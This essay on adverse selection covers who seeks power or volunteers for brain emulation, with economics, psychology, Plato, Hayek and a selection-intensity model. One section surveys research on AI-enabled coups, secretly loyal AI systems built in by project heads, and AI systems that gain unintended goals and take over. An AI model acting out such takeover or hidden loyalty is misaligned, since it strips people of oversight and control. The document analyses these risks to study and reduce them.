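# Adverse selection among people who seek power or volunteer to be uploaded

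## What does adverse selection mean here, and why would it matter for brain emulation?

In economics, adverse selection occurs when the people who accept an offer are worse, on some hidden quality, than the population that received it. The usual example is health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to fall ill. The same reasoning can apply to offers of power. If the people who most want to govern or command are on average more callous or dishonest than other people, then any process that relies on volunteers starts with a poor pool of candidates, however carefully it chooses among them.

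The worry is unusually sharp in discussions of whole brain emulation, a so far hypothetical technology for humans that would scan a person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Writers call both the person and the copy an upload. An upload might think far faster than anyone alive and run as thousands of copies at once, and somebody would have to volunteer to be the first.

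### From used cars to offers of power

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gave the idea its standard form, using the example of a market in used cars. Owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should sell. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. The same problem arises at any price p, because the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2 and buyers value them at 3p/4, which is less than p. Nothing sells, although trade would have created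 an average of half a unit of value per car if buyers could see quality. Under less extreme assumptions, only the worse cars sell, as CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* notes.

Insurance works the same way. Akerlof asked why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance when insurers could have charged them more. He argued that each rise in the premium drives out healthier applicants and leaves those who are increasingly sure they will need to claim, so the insurer's costs rise with its prices. A 1956 survey he cites found that 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65. Two details of his account bear on the choice of leaders. According to a textbook he quotes, insurers were likely to take "a second look" at anyone who sought a policy without being approached by an agent. And group policies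 bought through employers drew a healthier pool, because people generally need adequate health to hold a job.

Offering people power is more like selling insurance than selling used cars, because wanting power may itself be a bad sign. The parallel is imperfect, since insurance applicants know something about their own health, while people who seek power may not know that they are callous. Adverse selection only requires that the traits that attract people to power tend to occur with traits that would make them dangerous in using it. The theory doesn't guarantee that they do. People also seek office out of duty or because they are good at the work, and if most seekers are like this, they will be better than the general population, which economists call advantageous selection.

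What people must give up to accept an offer also affects who accepts it. A high insurance premium leaves only the applicants who expect to claim the most. Similarly, an offer of power that requires a great sacrifice, such as the loss of one's body, might leave only those who want power most and the dying, who have little to lose. There is no obvious reason to think the dying are worse than anyone else.

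### How emulation would work

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match what a brain does, while an emulation must do so by reproducing the brain's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The distinction also matters for character, because a faithful emulation would carry over dispositions that the person had kept out of the diary.

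The work has three stages. While the subject is alive, researchers record the activity of as many neurons as they can. Next, to map the wiring, they fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fiber from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, programmers build a model in which each neuron responds to its inputs, tune it against the recordings, and connect it to a real or virtual body. The mapping destroys the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as something done after death. A method that spares the brain may eventually be developed. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Whole brain emulation*, cites a 2013 paper by Eth and colleagues on tiny probes that would gather the data inside a living brain,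 but that paper counts the probes as one of the two most uncertain elements of the prospect. The first volunteers would therefore probably give up their biological lives, or the last part of them.

In return they might get a kind of power nobody has had. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American opinion piece on the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, gives two reasons: faster hardware would let an upload think faster than a biological human, and its operators could copy it like any other file. A thousand copies running at a hundred times human speed would do 100,000 person-years of thinking in one calendar year.

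Existing machines come nowhere near this. The closest thing to a model of a whole human brain is a simulation by a team at Fudan University in China, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of that report's co-authors, adds that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of a researcher's own brain. The scan was almost certainly too coarse to preserve anyone's character. But the most convenient brain to scan belonged to someone on the project, and that could easily happen again when scans are good enough to preserve character.

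As of late 2026, human emulation remains a long way off. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The largest, announced in September 2026 in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. It contains 166,700 neurons, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. That article also stresses how much any such map leaves out, including the strength of individual connections, how learning alters them, and the chemicals that switch one circuit between quite different behaviors. The largest human brain sample imaged finely enough to show connections is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning the rest within a decade would take some 30,000 electron microscopes. In March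 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, but its own head of engineering agreed that its model was not a full copy. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that a University of Washington group had trained a simulated fly body to walk using a worm's wiring, so lifelike movement is poor evidence of a fly's mind. New projects continue to start, including a five-year Stanford effort to build a digital twin of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that its feasibility is in question. The Asimov Press essay expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades.

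### Why the donor's character matters

Some people have proposed emulation as a safer route to powerful artificial intelligence, because human values would come with the brain. It is unclear what goals other kinds of advanced AI have, or whether they have any. An emulation would presumably begin with the motives of the person it copies, and people have a lot of practice at understanding one another's motives. 80,000 Hours sets out this case, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), along with several doubts. The motives might not survive in so alien an environment. The research might help engineers build AI that borrows from the brain without copying anyone, which Bostrom thought less safe than other AI. A more capable AI might also follow emulation, and the world would then face two dangerous transitions. Finally, humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and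 cruel.

This last doubt is more serious than it may seem, because a scan captures one brain, and not everyone has the "human values" that the argument relies on. A faithful copy of someone who cares about other people will care about them too, at least at first, but if the donor is indifferent to others, better scanning only reproduces that indifference more accurately. So the safety argument also needs a premise about who is scanned, and a premise about the average person will not be enough if the volunteers are unusual. The choice of donor matters even more because digital people would not age or die. 80,000 Hours warns that their values could therefore persist for a very long time, in the worst case as a stable totalitarian regime.

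Emulation may arrive too late to serve as a route to AI. The Asimov Press author took up the subject mainly hoping to limit the dangers of advanced AI, and is now less certain of that motive because AI is developing so quickly. The question of character would remain, because it applies to anyone who gains control of a very powerful technology.

### The dark triad and how psychologists measure it

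Psychologists who study harmful character mostly work with three overlapping traits called the dark triad. Machiavellianism is the calculating, manipulative pursuit of self-interest. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance, with a need for admiration. Psychopathy is callousness and a lack of guilt, often with boldness and impulsiveness. Some researchers add sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, and call the four the dark tetrad.

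*What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews this research, focusing on who might one day control powerful AI. People who score high on one of the traits tend to score high on the others, which may point to a single underlying factor. Each trait varies by degree, and the cutoff for calling someone a "psychopath" is fairly arbitrary. By the usual cutoffs, at least about 2 percent of the general population would qualify for a diagnosis of psychopathy, and a similar share for narcissistic personality disorder. The essay also warns against judging people's character by the causes they support. Stalin probably had strong dark traits, yet he repeatedly risked prison and death for communism. So a volunteer's sincere wish to improve the world doesn't show that the volunteer is safe to copy.

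Most research on these traits relies on self-report questionnaires. A common one, the Short Dark Triad, asks respondents how far they agree with 27 statements, nine for each trait. It is cheap enough to give to thousands of people. Its main weakness is that respondents control the answers, and a talent for deceiving others is part of what the questionnaire is supposed to detect. Studies cited in *What is malevolence?* find that people have at least partial insight into their dark traits, and that those with high levels tend to hide them. This contradicts the earlier view of Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who wrote the first clinical description of psychopathy, that psychopaths have no capacity to see themselves as others see them. An anonymous survey can therefore measure these traits to some extent. If a committee used the same questionnaire to choose the first upload, however, it might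 measure little beyond the candidate's ability to guess what the committee wants to hear.

Questionnaires also have a selection problem. According to the same essay, over 16 percent of more than 37,000 people in one analysis agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering with them. But the survey's website is devoted to the dark side of personality, and people who seek out such a test may not resemble the public.

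The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed the Psychopathy Checklist in work with prisoners. To avoid relying on the subject's word, a trained assessor conducts a long interview, reads the person's file and scores 20 items at 0, 1 or 2, for a total of up to 40. North American researchers commonly treat 30 as the threshold for psychopathy. The checklist's origin makes it less suitable for people outside prison, because several items concern juvenile delinquency and criminal record, and the assessor needs the kind of file that prisons keep but companies don't. A ruthless person who has never broken the law, or whose crimes went unnoticed, can get a modest score.

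The remaining option is to ask other people, such as colleagues, subordinates, spouses or biographers. They have less reason to flatter the subject, but they see only what the subject lets them see. *What is malevolence?* cites evidence that people with strong dark traits make somewhat worse impressions than others, which suggests that raters notice something. It also notes that narcissists can be charming on first meeting, and that being slightly less liked does little to keep someone from power. People who rate well-known leaders also know how those leaders' careers turned out, and may infer their character from the results.

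### Four links

The worry about uploads, and about powerful people generally, runs together four claims:

1. People with harmful traits want power more than other people do.
2. They win it more often.
3. Their traits lead to harm once they hold it.
4. Copying and speed enlarge that harm.

A trait can make people more likely to seek power without making them more likely to get it, and the reverse is also possible. Seeking power involves self-selection, since some people put themselves forward and others don't. Getting it depends on selection by others, such as voters, boards, rivals or, for an upload, whoever runs the scanner. Some writers have proposed screening candidates at that point. Someone might crave power but never get it because they quarrel with everyone and cannot keep to a plan. *What is malevolence?* presents this as somewhat reassuring, since the callousness in psychopathy tends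 to come with impulsiveness, which does not help a career. Conversely, narcissists might be no keener than others on a demanding job but still get it because interviewers mistake their confidence for competence.

Whether selfish people do harm in power depends a good deal on the checks they face. A selfish minister who has to deal with courts, newspapers and an election in two years may do little damage, and may even do useful work to get the credit. The same selfishness is much more dangerous without those checks.

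The claim about copying and speed is about the technology, so its truth doesn't depend on the donor's character. An upload that runs at ordinary speed on one machine, with other people controlling the power supply, has no special advantage. If it gains the ability to copy itself freely, copying increases a kind person's influence as readily as a cruel one's. In both cases, it removes the moderating effect of colleagues with other temperaments. A ruthless official in an ordinary government works with people some of whom will object, leak information or resign, whereas a staff made up of his own copies would all start out with the same defect.

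Some danger would remain even if people with dark traits neither sought power nor won it more often than others. If 2 percent of the population meets the threshold for psychopathy, a lottery for the first upload would pick such a person one time in fifty. Adverse selection means that the actual process picks such people more often than a lottery would. *What is malevolence?* argues that this probably happens, because malevolent people outside prison plausibly have more motivation to obtain power, more ability to obtain it and better odds of keeping it. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

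## Who has argued that people who want power should not have it, and are they right?

The idea that wanting to rule counts against a person is at least as old as Plato. His *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, gives two arguments for it, one about the character of people who seek office and the other about what happens to a city when people fight over office.

### Plato's reluctant rulers

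In Book I, Socrates is arguing with Thrasymachus, who holds that rulers rule for their own benefit. Socrates replies that ruling is like medicine: its proper purpose is to benefit the people on the receiving end, so nobody does it without pay. The pay may be money, honor or a penalty for refusing. In the translation that Lapham's Quarterly prints, Glaucon, another speaker, asks what this penalty could be. Socrates explains that the worst penalty for refusing to rule is having to live under someone worse. Good people look down on the love of money and of honor, so only this penalty will move them. Perhaps, he adds, that is why people think it shameful to seek office before anyone compels them to. The argument runs:

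1. People who rule willingly do so for money or honor.
2. Good people don't care enough about money or honor to rule for them.
3. So good people rule only under pressure, and someone who is eager to rule is probably not good.

The first premise leaves out people who want office in order to do something with it. A doctor who runs for mayor because the town's water is poisoning children may want the job badly while caring little for the salary or the title. Plato's penalty for refusing to rule, which is being ruled by someone worse, also gives people a reason to campaign hard. To voters, someone campaigning to avoid that penalty may look as eager for office as the worse candidate.

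The argument also shows, at most, that good people are reluctant to hold office. A reluctant person may not be good, because people also avoid office when they are lazy, timid, ill, better paid elsewhere or indifferent to how others live. Suppose that 10 people in 100 are good and that all 10 are reluctant, along with 60 of the other 90. Choosing a ruler at random from the reluctant, rather than from everyone, would raise the chance of getting a good one from one in ten to one in seven. Even that gain might not last, because ambitious people will learn to fake reluctance once it helps them win office. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that many dictators have portrayed themselves, often successfully, as selfless visionaries.

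Turning away people who want power may also exclude most of the able candidates. People tend to enjoy what they do well, and someone who has run a town competently has good grounds for wanting to run a province. But ability and character are separate qualities, so the eager may also include more than their share of ruthless people. Whether to prefer reluctant candidates then depends on whether incompetence or malice does more damage in the job. Incompetence may well do more where courts and elections limit what the holder can do, but Plato's suspicion of eager candidates makes more sense where nothing limits the holder, because malice is then the greater worry.

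His second argument comes in Book VII, after the allegory of the cave. The philosophers who are to govern Plato's city would rather go on studying, but they owe the city for their education and must take their turn ruling. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, *The Republic of Plato*, Socrates tells them that the state with the most reluctant rulers is always the best and most quietly governed. He argues that a city needs rulers who know of a better life than ruling, because people whose own lives are poor in good things treat office as a prize and fight over it, which ruins both them and the state.

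This second argument holds up better than the first, because it doesn't require eager people to be bad. Two honest politicians, each convinced that the other would be a disaster, can wreck a country by fighting over office. A ruler with a life to go back to also has less reason to cling to office. But Plato selects his rulers through many years of training and testing, not for their reluctance. They are reluctant because they have come to love something else more than ruling. A city that forced unwilling strangers into office would get reluctant rulers without the training. Modern states have also found another way to deal with the fighting, by making the contest peaceful and repeating it every few years.

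### Hayek on why the worst get on top

Plato's arguments are about who comes forward to rule, while Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, was more interested in who wins power. In "Why the Worst Get on Top", the tenth chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued against the view that totalitarian states had their worst features only because thugs happened to set them up, and that decent people could run the same kind of state decently.

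Hayek starts from a country that has decided to plan its whole economy, but whose parliament cannot agree on a plan. The public grows impatient, and whoever leads the largest group ready to act as one has the opportunity to take power. Hayek gives three reasons why the worst elements of a society are likely to form that group. First, the more educated people are, the more their tastes and opinions differ, so a large group with very similar values will have to come from people with lower moral and intellectual standards. Second, since this group is not large enough, the leader will add docile and gullible people, who have no strong convictions and will accept any creed they hear loudly and often enough. Third, people agree more easily on something negative, such as hatred of an enemy or envy of the better off, than on any positive task.

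All three reasons concern followers. The argument works even if bad people want power no more than good people do, because it is about which leaders can assemble a crowd, which is selection by others. Later in the chapter, Hayek adds that a government that puts one goal above everything else needs staff who will deceive, spy and intimidate. Decent people turn these jobs down, and superiors promote those who accept them, so self-selection and selection by others work together. He cites the economist Frank Knight, who thought that people who dislike power were about as likely to end up running such a state as a tender-hearted person was to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation.

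The first of the three reasons is the weakest. Ordinary political parties win elections with supporters who disagree about a lot and accept compromises. Hayek would reply that a central planner cannot compromise this way, because the planner has to rank everyone's needs on a single scale. If so, the argument applies to movements that demand unanimity and has little to do with ordinary coalitions. The third reason applies more widely. Althaus and Baumann cite a 2019 study by Alessandro Nai, who found that political candidates with stronger dark triad traits ran more negative campaigns and appealed more to fear. If hatred unites people more easily than hope does, such candidates may have an advantage in democracies too, although the study does not show that their campaigns succeed.

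The point about the staff is the most convincing, because it depends on what the work involves and doesn't require a low opinion of the uneducated. It applies only to governments in which cruelty is part of the work, and even there the selection is imperfect. Althaus and Baumann name five people who came to power in rather autocratic regimes and pursued relatively beneficial policies: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Gorbachev is hard to reconcile with Hayek's argument, because he rose from the bottom of the Soviet Communist Party. Juan Carlos and Marcus Aurelius are easier to reconcile with it, because neither had to win the kind of contest Hayek describes. Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, and the emperor Antoninus Pius adopted Marcus Aurelius.

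Examples on either side don't show how often the worst people gain power. A list of tyrants such as Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot leaves out the callous people who tried for power and failed. Hindsight also biases accounts of those who succeeded, as Althaus and Baumann concede.

They also argue that inheritance, like a lottery, gives a country rulers who are as likely to be malevolent as anyone else in the population, which may be better than fierce competition if competition favors the ruthless. They probably overrate inheritance, since they also hold that dark traits are partly genetic, and conquerors founded many royal houses.

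### Who would be uploaded first?

Althaus and Baumann want to screen would-be uploads for malevolence, especially the first ones, because they think the earliest uploads would have great power to shape the society that followed. They refer to a 2002 paper on existential risks by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an upload repeatedly improves its own intelligence until nobody can compete with it, and the world comes to reflect the preferences of one egoist. The scenario illustrates what a selfish first upload might do, but gives no reason to expect that the first upload will be selfish.

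One possible reason is that selfish people want power more. Althaus and Baumann suspect this is true of business, military and political leaders, but it may not be true of people who volunteer to be uploaded. A calculating egoist has easier ways to gain power than having his brain sliced up. He would also have to believe that the copy would be him, because otherwise he would die and somebody else would have the power. Volunteers who don't believe this would be giving up their lives for other people, for science or for the glory of having a copy. That glory might appeal to a narcissist, but probably not to a Machiavellian.

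Writers on internet forums have proposed a different route, which goes through risk:

1. The first scans will probably destroy the brain, and may not work.
2. People who volunteer anyway will tend to be more tolerant of risk than other people.
3. People who tolerate risk tend to be less cautious in general.
4. So the first uploads will tend to be incautious people, at a time when an incautious change to an upload's mind could do lasting damage.

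The second premise is plausible but has exceptions. For someone with a few weeks to live, a scan with a one in five chance of working may be the cautious choice. People who overrate the chance of success would also volunteer, without thinking they were risking much. They would be a different worry, because overconfident people make mistakes that thrill-seekers might see coming.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which conflates risk to oneself, such as a mountain rescuer accepts to protect others, with risk to other people, such as a drunk driver imposes for his own convenience. A destructive scan mainly endangers the volunteer, so accepting one is, by itself, weak evidence of how a person would treat others. People who take one kind of risk may still be more likely to take the other. Althaus and Baumann cite research linking dark triad traits, particularly psychopathy, with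 extreme risk-taking. How strong that link is among people who volunteer for dangerous work is an empirical question.

Participants in the same discussions have pointed to two things that might reduce the effect. One is scanning the frozen brains of people who have already died. Nobody would then have to accept a fatal procedure, but the people scanned would still be an unusual group, because they paid to have their brains frozen. The other is that enthusiasts for uploading overlap with people who worry about the safety of advanced AI, and who might therefore be careful. But even if people who worry about AI tend to like the idea of uploading, the typical person who likes the idea may never have thought about AI safety.

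Another argument is that the pursuit of greater intelligence would select directly for callousness. Since nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, an upload that wanted to become more intelligent might have to use trial and error, making many altered copies of itself and keeping the best. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so the process would produce large numbers of damaged and perhaps suffering minds. Uploads that found this horrifying would refuse, leaving only those that didn't mind to go ahead.

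This selection would take place after uploading, among the uploads themselves. It could be severe, because one unscrupulous upload could overtake a hundred scrupulous ones unless somebody had the authority to stop it. One proposed remedy is therefore to put the technology under strict regulation or a single owner. The outcome would then depend on whoever was in control rather than on a race among uploads, so the character of that person or group would matter a great deal. The argument also assumes that self-improvement would work in this crude way, so a better understanding of the brain would weaken it.

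Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a world in which volunteers' motives matter much less. His emulated people, or ems, work for a living in a very competitive economy. Copies are cheap, so an employer who finds an excellent engineer can hire ten thousand copies of her. Hanson therefore expects most ems to descend from a small number of the most productive humans, probably fewer than a thousand. Employers would do the selecting, which could easily be an advantage, since they generally want people who are reliable and work well in teams. They would also know more about the people they hire than any employer does now, because a firm that had watched one copy work for twenty years would know a lot about the next.

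The traits employers want can still be bad for everyone else. Althaus and Baumann note that psychopathy and narcissism could be useful to a company in negotiating, motivating employees or winning public approval. If ruthless ems are the most profitable negotiators, companies will make more copies of them. Althaus and Baumann add that, even if none of the first ems were malevolent, competition could bring malevolence back later. The first volunteer's character could have a large effect if the first upload quickly gains control over all the others, as in Bostrom's scenario, but it matters less than the traits firms reward if thousands of firms are free to choose whom to copy.

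### Would a person who seized power with AI be unusually bad?

Uploading remains hypothetical, but since 2025 a similar debate has developed about people who might use AI to take control of a country or the world. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why this could become easier. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. In future, leaders might replace those people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders, and the heads of AI projects could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others will rely on.

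If that happened, Hayek's argument would largely stop applying, because a leader with a loyal machine army doesn't need a gullible crowd. The usual protections would also disappear, since nobody would be in a position to refuse an order. Self-selection would remain, because the few people with access to the technology would differ in whether they were willing to use it to take power.

In a research note he describes as rough, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. He expects future AI systems to behave better by human standards than a randomly chosen human. But he argues for comparing the humans and AIs that would try to take over, since average ones may never try. He thinks such a human would probably be "a pretty self-obsessed dark-triad kind of person".

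An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the result. Suppose the goodness of people's values follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only people below -2 would seize power. About 2 percent of people fall below that line, and their average is about -2.4. Suppose AI systems have a higher average, 1, but nobody is sure how they will turn out, so their standard deviation is 3. About 16 percent of them fall below the same line, with an average of about -3.6. The AI systems are better on average, but the ones that seize power are worse than the humans who do. A bell curve also puts most of the people below the line only just below it. Davidson suspects that the real human distribution has a longer tail of very bad people, which would make the typical human usurper worse than in this example.

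Davidson qualifies this view, writing that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. A fanatic with generous aims but no scruples about how to achieve them would seize power, while a selfish person who respects the law might not. So a takeover is strong evidence that the person lacks scruples, but weaker evidence that they are cruel.

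Seizing power is still better evidence against someone than wanting to hold office, which can come from duty or skill. Someone who takes control of a country by force or deception has shown that they will override everyone else's wishes. Plato identified the main exception, which is that a person may feel obliged to seize power if they believe a worse rival is about to seize it first. This could happen to decent people during a race to build powerful AI, but people with bad motives would give the same excuse.

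Davidson leans toward thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. Much of the disagreement in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* is about how bad an AI takeover would be. One objection is that training often gives AI systems goals that nobody intended, so an AI that took over could easily have goals incompatible with human survival. Almost no competent human wants humanity to go extinct. Human rulers also want things from other people, such as love, admiration or fear, so they need other people to be alive.

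Another commenter replied that this record is a poor guide, because no one has ever held such power. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation. The commenter thought that if Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred, he might well have killed more than 95 percent of humanity, and that future dictators may find AI companions more satisfying than people. The first side answered that humanity might recover from even a terrible human regime, but could not recover from extinction.

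The choice between these dangers depends heavily on how bad the human would be. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter considered the possibility that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. A 20 percent chance of AI takeover would then mean an average loss of about 20 percent, and letting a human take over first would reduce that to 10 percent. Another participant pointed out that this assumes a human takeover would displace the good and bad alternatives equally. If the human would destroy half of the future's value, letting them take over first would reduce the average loss only if an AI takeover were more likely than not.

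Davidson also gives a reason to expect less harm from a human usurper. People with dark traits often behave badly because they gain from it, and a ruler who already has everything would gain little by hurting others. In 2026 some forum writers went further and argued that completely secure power would improve most people. They said that past tyrants feared rivals and had to take money from their subjects, whereas a ruler with a loyal superintelligence could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Opponents cite Leopold II, who was a tolerable king in Belgium, where the constitution limited him, but a murderous one in the Congo, where people had no protection from him. The optimists answer that Leopold used forced labor to get rubber, and that a ruler with unlimited machines would need neither. That may be true of rulers motivated by greed, but it doesn't apply to those who enjoy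 cruelty or want revenge, and Davidson thinks a human is more likely than an AI to have those motives.

Power might also reach people who never set out to take it. *New 80k problem profile*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about extreme concentrations of power, describes two fears among people who study the problem. Some mostly fear that a company head or a head of state will seize control deliberately. Others fear that economic forces could give a few people enormous power even if they weren't seeking it. In the second case, power would go to whoever already owned or ran the right companies, whether or not they would have been willing to stage a coup. Their character would depend on how people come to own and run companies.

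## How far could a weak link between ambition and bad character change who comes forward?

None of these arguments measures how strongly wanting power is linked to bad character. The link may well be weak, because people want power for many reasons. But very few people ever come forward for great power, and selecting people at the extreme of one trait can noticeably shift a second trait even when the two are only loosely related. Breeders rely on this effect. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* shows how to calculate it when a breeder selects apples by, for example, an instrument's reading of acidity and wants to know how much tarter the fruit will taste. The same calculation works for volunteers, with the desire for power in place of the reading and a harmful trait in place of the taste.

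### A model of volunteers

Suppose that desire for power and a harmful trait such as callousness jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a correlation of r. Only the keenest fraction p of the population comes forward. The average volunteer's level of the harmful trait then follows in three steps:

1. If p is 1 percent, the cut-off lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average desire for power. (About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.)
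2. The volunteers' average desire is higher than the cut-off, because some of them exceed it by a wide margin. This average, i(p), equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by p. Here that is 0.0267 / 0.01, or 2.67 standard deviations.
3. Each extra standard deviation of desire goes with r extra standard deviations of the harmful trait, on average. So the average harmful trait among volunteers is higher than in the population by r × i(p).

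Breeders call i(p) the selection intensity. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, attribute the straight-line relationship in the third step to the assumption of joint normality.

With r at 0.18, the volunteers' average on the harmful trait rises by 0.48 standard deviations. The volunteers still differ from one another almost as much as people in general do, so the bell curve effectively moves to the right by about half a standard deviation. This makes little difference in the middle of the curve but a lot at the far end, where the curve falls steeply. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for personnel selection, sets out the integral over both traits that gives the exact share of volunteers beyond some level of the harmful trait. The table gives the results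 when the keenest 1 percent come forward. "Worst 1 percent" means the 1 percent of the population with the most of the harmful trait.

| Correlation r | Rise in average harmful trait (standard deviations) | Share of volunteers from the worst 1 percent | Chance that ten random volunteers include at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 0.18 | 0.48 | 3.0% | 27% |
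| 0.30 | 0.80 | 5.6% | 44% |

These illustrative values of r range from a very weak correlation to one that personality researchers would call large. Only surveys can show which is closest to the truth.

### How much a small correlation matters

A correlation of 0.18 between ambition and bad character triples the share of volunteers who come from the worst 1 percent of people, even though each trait accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the other.

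Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, dealt with the same puzzle at the Western Electric Company. Employers then were disappointed with job tests because a standard measure rated a test that correlated 0.20 with job performance as only 2 percent efficient. Taylor and Russell replied that even a weak test is useful to a firm that hires only a small share of its applicants. In their tables, if 5 percent of applicants would be satisfactory and the firm hires the top 5 percent on such a test, 11 percent of its recruits will be satisfactory. If it hires the top half, only 7 percent will be. An offer of power that attracts callous people works like one of these tests, except that it selects for a bad trait.

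The effect is proportionally larger for rarer kinds of people. With r at 0.18, the worst one in a thousand people make up 0.4 percent of volunteers, four times their share of the population. The effect also grows slowly as the pool narrows. The worst 1 percent make up about 2 percent of volunteers if the keenest tenth of the population comes forward, 5 percent if only the keenest one in ten thousand does, and 7 percent if only the keenest one in a million does.

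Having few places to fill doesn't guarantee a narrow pool. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* gives an example in which a tenth of the pigs have damage and the breeder knows only which ones. Keeping the best 5 percent then achieves no more than removing the damaged tenth, because the breeder can't tell the undamaged pigs apart. Similarly, if a tenth of the population would accept an offer of power and the organizers draw lots among them, p is 10 percent, however few people they need.

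At r = 0.18, about 97 percent of the volunteers still fall outside the worst 1 percent, and almost a third have less of the harmful trait than the average person. So wanting power is weak evidence about any one candidate. Treating a volunteer as dangerous on this evidence would be unfair and usually mistaken.

The tripling matters more when one dangerous person can do great damage. Picking one person at random from volunteers, instead of by lottery, raises the chance of getting someone from the worst 1 percent from 1 to 3 percent. For a group of ten, the chance of getting at least one rises from about 10 to about 27 percent. One such member might achieve little on a committee that decides by majority, but among ten uploads who could copy themselves freely, one would be enough to do great damage. A group of a hundred would include at least one such person 63 percent of the time if chosen by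 lottery, and about 95 percent of the time if chosen from volunteers. Large groups therefore need safeguards against dangerous members whether or not there is adverse selection.

A study of only the people who came forward could easily miss the effect. *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, a study of stock markets by Malevergne and Sornette, gives a formula for the correlation that remains between two normal variables after selection on one of them. By that formula, a correlation of 0.18 falls to about 0.06 among the keenest 1 percent, because they differ so little in keenness. A researcher would need roughly ten times as many people to detect the smaller correlation. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a more general version: as selection on one normal variable becomes more extreme, its correlation with the other falls toward zero among those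 selected, while the average of the other can go on rising. So even if ambitious executives turned out to be no more callous than other executives, executives as a group could still be more callous than the public, and researchers would have to compare the two groups to find out.

### Errors in measuring the correlation

Questionnaires measure both traits imperfectly, and random errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose that 70 percent of the variation in each set of scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is random error. A measured correlation of 0.18 would then imply a true one of about 0.26, and the worst 1 percent would make up 4.5 percent of volunteers instead of 3 percent.

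When people select themselves, the true correlation matters, because they act on their actual desire and not on their score. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* points out that when others do the selecting, they usually have only observed scores, such as results on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Noise in those scores weakens the selection, whether its effects are good or bad.

Other errors can make the correlation look too strong. Some people admit unflattering things more readily than others, so they may report more callousness and more ambition even when they have no more of either. Definitions of dark traits can also overlap with ambition. Althaus and Baumann describe Machiavellianism as including an obsession with power or wealth, and narcissism as including an obsession with fame or power. If a questionnaire counts wanting power as part of a dark trait, scores for that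 trait will correlate with wanting power even if ambitious people treat others no worse than anyone else does. A correlation between ambition and callousness or cruelty would be better evidence of danger.

### If extreme people do not fit the bell curve

The model applies a bell curve to people at the extremes, where there is least reason to trust it. Other distributions can make the selection effect much stronger or much weaker.

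A weak link would have a larger effect if extremes tend to occur together. Malevergne and Sornette compare the normal distribution with Student's t, which has fatter tails. With normal variables, the chance that someone extreme on one trait is equally extreme on the other shrinks toward zero as the cut-offs rise, for any correlation below 1. With Student's t, it stays above zero, even when the correlation is zero or somewhat negative. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) explains that this happens with shares because they all become more volatile together, so a huge rise in one suggests a turbulent market in which others may also move a lot. The human equivalent would be that some people tend to be extreme in everything.

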